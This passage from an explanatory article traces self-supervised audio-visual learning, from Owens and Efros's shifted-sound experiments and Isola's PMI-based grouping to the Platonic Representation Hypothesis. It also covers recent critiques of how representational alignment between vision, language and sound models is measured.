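Matching also may not require a network to use movement, because one frame may be enough to reject a sound from another video, for instance when the picture shows a kitchen and the sound is of a street. To remove this limitation, Owens and Efros (2018), in *Audio-Visual Scene Analysis with Self-Supervised Multisensory Features*, took the picture and sound from the same video and shifted the sound by 2.0 to 5.8 seconds in half of the clips, so that the network had to relate sound to movement. It detected the shift with only 59.9%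 accuracy, where chance is 50%. People reached 66.6% on an easier version with longer clips.

Despite that score, the network had learned useful features. After further training to recognise human actions in video, it reached 82.1%, compared with 68.1% for the same network without the sound task. A version trained on mismatched videos instead of shifted ones reached 78.7%. The harder training task led to lower accuracy on the task itself but more useful features, while the 0.04-second shortcut had the opposite effect.

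### When a second modality does harm

Current audio-visual systems often combine matching with prediction. In *CAV-MAE Sync*, Araujo, Rouditchenko and colleagues (2025) train a model to place matching sounds and images close together in its representation and to reconstruct hidden parts of them. Their model aligns sounds and images more finely than earlier versions did, and they report that it outperformed more complex designs at retrieving, classifying and locating sounds. The hoped-for application has changed little since the drumstick work. MIT News' *AI learns how vision and sound are connected, without human intervention* suggests that the model could someday help robots interact with the world.

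Researchers have become more careful about assuming that a second modality helps. Dufumier, Castillo Navarro and colleagues (2025) argue in *What to Align in Multimodal Contrastive Learning?* that alignment captures only what the modalities share. For example, a car's colour doesn't affect its engine noise, so a network trained only to match cars to engine noise can discard the colour and still do the task.

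Van Assel, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *When to Align, When to Predict*, worked out when the shared part is the wrong part. Two modalities may share a *signal*, which matters for the task, and also a *nuisance*, which does not. If the task is to recognise objects in video, for example, loud wind that goes with open landscapes would be a nuisance. In the simplest version of their linear model, each method recovers the signal under these conditions:

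$$\text{alignment: } \frac{\kappa^2}{\sqrt{(\kappa^2+\gamma_x)(\kappa^2+\gamma_y)}} > \nu \qquad\quad \text{prediction: } \frac{\kappa^2}{\sqrt{\kappa^2+\gamma_x}} > \nu\,\sigma$$

Here κ² is the strength of the shared signal, and γₓ and γᵧ are the noise in that signal in the source and the target. The nuisance has correlation ν between the two modalities and standard deviation σ in the target.

If a signal has strength 1 and no noise, both left-hand sides equal 1. If the nuisance has a correlation of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 3, alignment succeeds because 0.5 is less than 1, but prediction fails because 0.5 × 3 is 1.5, which is greater than 1. Predicting the nuisance removes more of the error than predicting the signal does, so a network with limited room in its representation learns the nuisance first and can reach a low error without having learned the signal. The size of the nuisance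 doesn't affect alignment, but alignment fails when the nuisance is almost perfectly correlated across the modalities. If both conditions fail, neither method recovers the whole signal.

The ambient-sound network is one of the prediction methods. By this analysis, averaging the sound over several seconds and dividing out the loudness were good choices, because both remove variation from the target that has little to do with objects. The version that predicted the spectrum at a single instant did score lower, at 44.0. But Van Assel and colleagues proved their conditions only for linear networks, and their main experiments did not include video with sound.

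Their clearest real example comes from astronomy. They paired the spectra of stars, which record how much light a star gives off at each wavelength, with a space telescope's measurements of how the stars' brightness changes. With data from the Kepler telescope, alignment explained 62% of the variation in the stars' ages, while the better single source explained 47%. With data from another telescope, TESS, adding the brightness measurements made the estimates worse. The spectra alone explained 50% of the variation, compared with 43% for alignment and 40% for prediction. In a test on bone-marrow cells, which paired gene activity with surface proteins, alignment improved cell-type identification by less than the variation between training runs, and prediction made it worse in four runs out of five.

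## From co-occurring signals to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Isola's doctoral thesis, *The Discovery of Perceptual Structure from Visual Co-occurrences in Space and Time* (2015), opens with the observation that clown fish live next to sea anemones and lightning comes with thunder. He argued that people learn to see objects and events by noticing which things occur together more often than they would by chance. The neuroscientist Horace Barlow had called such cases "suspicious coincidences". Nobody looks for a connection when a streetlight flickers just as a crow flies over, because both events are common, but if hundreds of bats fill the midday sky at the start of an eclipse, the two events are probably linked.

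### Suspicious coincidences

Isola measured suspicion with *pointwise mutual information* (PMI):

$$\mathrm{PMI}(A,B) = \log \frac{P(A,B)}{P(A)\,P(B)}$$

The top of the fraction is how often A and B occur together, and the bottom is how often they would if they were unrelated. PMI is zero when A and B are unrelated, positive when they occur together more often than chance, and negative when they occur together less often.

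His main example is a zebra. A program that groups pixels by similar colour will separate the black stripes from the white ones. Suppose a program instead counts pairs of neighbouring pixels in a photograph of a zebra on grass, where 10% of the pixels are black, 10% white and 80% green. If 3% of the pairs are black then white, against the 1% expected by chance, their PMI is ln 3, or about 1.1. White is next to green only along the animal's outline. If 2% of the pairs are white then green, against an expected 8%, their PMI is ln 0.25, or about −1.4. The program therefore groups black with white and separates white from green, without any prior information about zebras.

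The counts have to come from that one photograph. Across a large collection, black next to white usually marks the edge between two objects, and PMI computed from the whole collection behaves much like an ordinary edge detector. With counts from each image separately, Isola's method achieved the best results of its time on a standard test of finding the boundaries people draw. Its lead was largest where the boundaries had to be placed precisely.

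Counting works for colours but not for larger image patches, because the same patch almost never appears twice. Isola instead trained a classifier to predict whether two patches came from the same neighbourhood. The classifier's optimal output depends on the same ratio as PMI, so it can estimate the association between patches that weren't in its training data. He used this method to group patches into objects, film frames into scenes and geotagged photographs into types of place. The first page mentions thunder, but all these experiments compare images with images.

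### Two views of one picture

Isola's next papers on learning without labels also dealt mostly with vision, but they treated parts of an image as separate signals. In 2017 Richard Zhang, Isola and Alexei Efros introduced the *split-brain autoencoder*, which separates a photograph into lightness and colour. Half of the network predicts colour from lightness, the other half predicts lightness from colour, and their combined features form the representation. Their earlier colourisation network had learned only the first task.

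In 2019, Yonglong Tian, Dilip Krishnan and Isola introduced *contrastive multiview coding*, which replaced prediction with matching. Given the lightness of one photograph, the network has to pick out that photograph's colour channels from those of many others. It does this by giving matching views similar vectors and mismatched views dissimilar ones, which is why the method is called *contrastive*. The views can also be maps of depth or of the direction each surface faces. In the researchers' tests, matching worked better than predicting one view from another, and adding views improved the representation.

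Like the drumstick experiment, both methods use one part of a recording as the training signal for another. Both also require knowing which parts belong together. In a photograph, lightness and colour are matched automatically because they come from the same pixels.

### If every modality recorded everything

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), with Isola as senior author, dropped that requirement in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They claim that networks trained with different objectives, on different data and in different modalities, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only shadows of the real world. On their project page, Huh and colleagues call the work a position paper and conjecture that the convergence will happen even when each network learns from one modality "on its own".

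"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives several reasons to expect this. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend towards simple solutions. These reasons don't specify what the shared representation would be, but the paper proposes one candidate, built on PMI.

The argument imagines a world made of separate events, one after another. Each modality records every event without loss, so that different events never produce the same picture or the same sound. A contrastive network receives pairs of observations from one modality and learns to tell pairs that occurred close together in time from pairs drawn at random. It turns each observation x into a vector f(x), and its score for a pair is the inner product of the two vectors. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the best score is

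$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b)\rangle = \mathrm{PMI}(x_a,x_b) + c$$

where c is a constant. This is the classification task from Isola's thesis, applied to moments in time.

Suppose that, for two moments a few minutes apart, the probability of lightning at the first is 0.01, the probability of rain at the second is 0.1, and the probability of both is 0.008. If the events were independent, the probability of both would be 0.001, so their PMI is ln 8, or about 2.08. A network trained only on pictures can learn this number from flashes and wet streets. Another network, trained only on sound, learns the same number from thunder and the hiss of rain, which occur at the same rates as the flashes and wet streets. The same holds for every other pair of events, so the two networks learn the same table of similarities, apart from a constant, although neither was trained on the other's modality.

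Now suppose that rain sounds exactly like leaves rustling on a clear day, and that rustling leaves are as common as rain but never occur near a lightning strike. The sound network receives the same hiss for both, with a total probability of 0.2. The hiss and thunder still occur together with probability 0.008, so the network learns a score of ln 4, or about 1.39, for that pair. The picture network still has a score of 2.08 for lightning with rain, and gives lightning with rustling leaves as low a score as it can. Adding a constant cannot fix the mismatch, because the scores for pairs without the hiss have not changed.

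Huh and colleagues accept this limit. Their proof covers only lossless recordings, and they suggest that otherwise two networks can align only as far as their inputs share information. Their example is touch, which could convey the shapes in a scene but not its colours. The proof also requires similarities that inner products can reproduce. They call this condition somewhat strict, but show that it can be met if the world is smooth enough.

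To test this on real data, they counted which pixel colours occur near each other in small photographs and arranged the colours so that pairs with high PMI were close together. They made another arrangement from a language model's representations of 20 colour words. Both roughly resembled the layout of colours in human perception. This is encouraging, but colour is a favourable case because it has few dimensions and a well-known structure.

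### A score of 0.16

The broader evidence comes from measuring *representational alignment*, the degree to which two networks agree on which inputs are similar. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each image, they found the ten nearest images in a vision network's representation and the ten nearest captions in a language model's, then counted how many of the ten matched:

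$$\text{alignment} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S_{\text{image}}(i)\cap S_{\text{text}}(i)|}{k}, \qquad k=10$$

Here S(i) is the set of nearest neighbours of item i. Alignment between language models and vision networks increased both with how well the language model predicted text and with how capable the vision network was. Among 78 vision networks, the ones that solved more tasks were more like one another.

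The highest alignment between vision and language was about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect, meaning the networks shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. Random lists would share about one in a hundred, so the agreement is real. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference still to be explained. The result also depends on the measure. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common alternative that compares all the similarities at once, showed only a very weak trend in their first attempts.

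Training on paired data still mattered. CLIP, a vision network trained on images with their captions, aligned with language models better than networks trained on images alone. More detailed captions also improved alignment, as one would expect if alignment were limited partly by the information captions leave out.

### More pictures, less agreement

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) that 1,024 images are too few. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car, so a vision network and a language model both choose it. In a collection of millions, the two may make different but reasonable choices, with the vision network choosing a car in the same pose and the language model choosing a caption about the same model of car.

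They kept the original 1,024 queries and enlarged the collection they searched. As it grew to 15 million, agreement between one vision network and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 for the ten nearest neighbours, and from 0.058 to 0.001 for the single nearest. Scores for pairs of networks within the same modality stayed between 0.35 and 0.62, so the larger search alone does not explain the drop. When the researchers also increased the number of neighbours to 1% of the collection, agreement between vision and language stayed stable. Networks in different modalities appear to share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently.

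In a test on ImageNet photographs, longer captions improved alignment only up to around 100 to 250 words, which did not close the gap. The link between model strength and alignment has also weakened. Recent language models score higher on reasoning tests without aligning any better with vision, although alignment still partly rises with scores on tests closer to predicting ordinary text.

Koepke and colleagues also tested sound, using 100,000 recordings and their captions. Agreement again fell as the collection grew, and stronger language models aligned no better with the sound network than weaker ones. The short audio captions may explain this. Still, sound is the modality closest to the drumstick work, and it does not show the trend that supports the hypothesis for pictures.

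A second challenge concerns the alignment scores. Gröger, Wen and Brbić point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that some measures give unrelated networks a positive score, and that this score rises with the number of dimensions in their vectors. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, which favours deeper networks because they have more pairs. Larger models can therefore seem more aligned for reasons unrelated to what they have learned.

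Their correction shuffles the captions so that they no longer belong to the images, then repeats the whole calculation, including the choice of the best layers. If τ is the score that only 5% of shuffled runs exceed, the corrected score for a measure with a maximum of 1 is

$$s_{\text{corrected}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

A raw score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20 becomes 0.125. The team applied this adjustment to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between alignment and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA but stayed near 0.85 for shared nearest neighbours. The team proposes an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which networks converge on which things are near each other but not on the overall layout. They describe it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, not a refutation.

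The two critiques are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. Gröger and colleagues call ten neighbours "local", but their collection also held 1,024 items, so ten neighbours are about 1% of it, the proportion at which Koepke and colleagues found stable agreement on broad categories. The larger collections show that this agreement is coarse, but it is more than an artefact of model size, as the correction shows.

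Efros, a co-author of *Back into Plato's Cave*, has advised three of the four researchers who proposed the hypothesis. "I think they're wrong, but that's what science is about," he said in the Quanta article *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality*. In the same article, Isola argued that finding what models have in common explains more than cataloguing their differences. That is a reason to look for convergence, but it does not address Koepke and colleagues' measurements. They thank Isola for discussing the disagreements openly, but he and his co-authors do not appear to have published a detailed reply.

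### Learning without pairs

In October 2025 Isola announced two papers from a year's work on the theory and applications of the hypothesis. One tests the prediction that, if images and text describe the same world, text should help train a vision system even when nobody has matched sentences to pictures.

Gupta, Sundaram and colleagues (2025), in *Better Together*, passed images and text in turn through a network with shared weights. Their theory treats each modality as a noisy measurement of the same quantities, so the information from independent measurements adds up. If images alone give an estimate of a quantity with a variance of 4, and text alone does the same, each contributes information of 1/4. Together they contribute 1/2, which reduces the variance to 2. The images and text don't have to be paired. But the theory is linear and assumes that we already know how each observation depends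 on the common quantities, whereas a real network has to learn this.

In practice, the gains were moderate. Across nine sets of photographs, adding text raised average accuracy from 81.54% to 83.99% when the researchers retrained the whole vision network. When they trained only a classifier, with one labelled image per category, accuracy rose from 45.52% to 51.36%. Text on unrelated subjects did not help. Unpaired images and text also improved recognition of everyday sounds.

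In these photograph tests, the data were "unpaired" in the sense that nobody had matched sentences to particular photographs. But each sentence and image carried a category name, so the labels still connected sentences about Siamese cats with pictures of them. A separate set of experiments trained the shared network without labels, which is closer to the hypothesis. The improvements there ranged from 0.35 to 3.62 percentage points, with the largest in detecting sarcasm in television clips.

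The other paper, *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (Wang, Isola and Cheung, 2025), studies how much a model trained only on text can reflect the other senses. The researchers gave captions to Qwen3, a family of text-only language models, and asked the models to imagine seeing or hearing what each caption described. They then averaged each model's internal representations over the course of its answer. Asking a model to imagine seeing brought the averaged representations closer to those of a vision network and further from those of a sound network. Asking it to imagine hearing had the opposite effect.

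The alignment depended on the content of the answers. Removing sensory words lowered it, and so did adding random visual words to the captions. On 2,334 questions about images, which the model answered from captions alone, asking it to imagine seeing the scene raised its score from 64.78 to 67.14. Alignment with sound remained lower than with vision. Wang and colleagues suggest that their sound network represents pitch, rhythm and timbre, which captions rarely describe. Their alignment tests used about 1,000 pairs each, so Koepke's objection to small collections also applies to them.

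These results support a weaker claim than full convergence. Text contains usable information about sights and sounds, partly because people have written so much about what they see and hear.

### Does the drumstick experiment anticipate the hypothesis?

The two projects share the premise that different modalities are views of one world. Neither the drumstick training nor the contrastive learning in the 2024 derivation needs human labels. In the MIT EECS profile *Understanding the nuances of human-like intelligence*, Isola calls language, images and sound "different shadows on the wall". The sight and sound of a drumstick hitting a cushion would be an example.

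The premise is much older than either project, as de Sa's example of a cow and its moo shows. The new claim in 2024 was that networks trained separately develop similar representations. The drumstick experiment did not test this, because its network learned from paired video and sound and was trained to make its predicted sounds match the real ones. The hypothesis predicts that representations will become similar even when networks are not trained to match. Huh and colleagues suggest that the main advantage of paired data may then be only that networks need fewer examples.

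The mathematics also differs. The 2024 derivation concerns which events occur near each other within one modality, such as thunder near rain, whereas the drumstick network learned which sound belongs to which picture. The drumstick recordings also break the derivation's main assumption, that each modality records everything about an event, because different materials can sound alike. Adding sound improved the recognition of materials because sight and sound led to different errors. If both had recorded everything, the second could have made learning easier but would have added no new information.

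Isola's thesis is more closely connected to the hypothesis than *Visually Indicated Sounds* is. Huh and colleagues cite the thesis and two related papers on grouping by PMI when they reduce their argument to finding a representation in which similarity equals PMI. They also cite contrastive multiview coding among earlier arguments related to their hypothesis. They do not mention *Visually Indicated Sounds* in the main text, appendices or reference list. The MIT EECS profile covers Isola's thesis, then his work on image translation at Berkeley, then the hypothesis, and also omits the paper. Isola does not appear to have connected *Visually Indicated Sounds* to the hypothesis in any published talk or interview.

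Visually Indicated Sounds therefore anticipates the premise of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, but it would be too strong to say that it anticipates the hypothesis itself. The Greatest Hits recordings could still be used for a small test of the hypothesis. One network would learn from the silent frames and another from the sounds, without being told which frames and sounds went together. The pairs would be used only to check whether the two networks placed the same strikes close together. Owens and colleagues did not run that experiment, and their results do not indicate how it would turn out.
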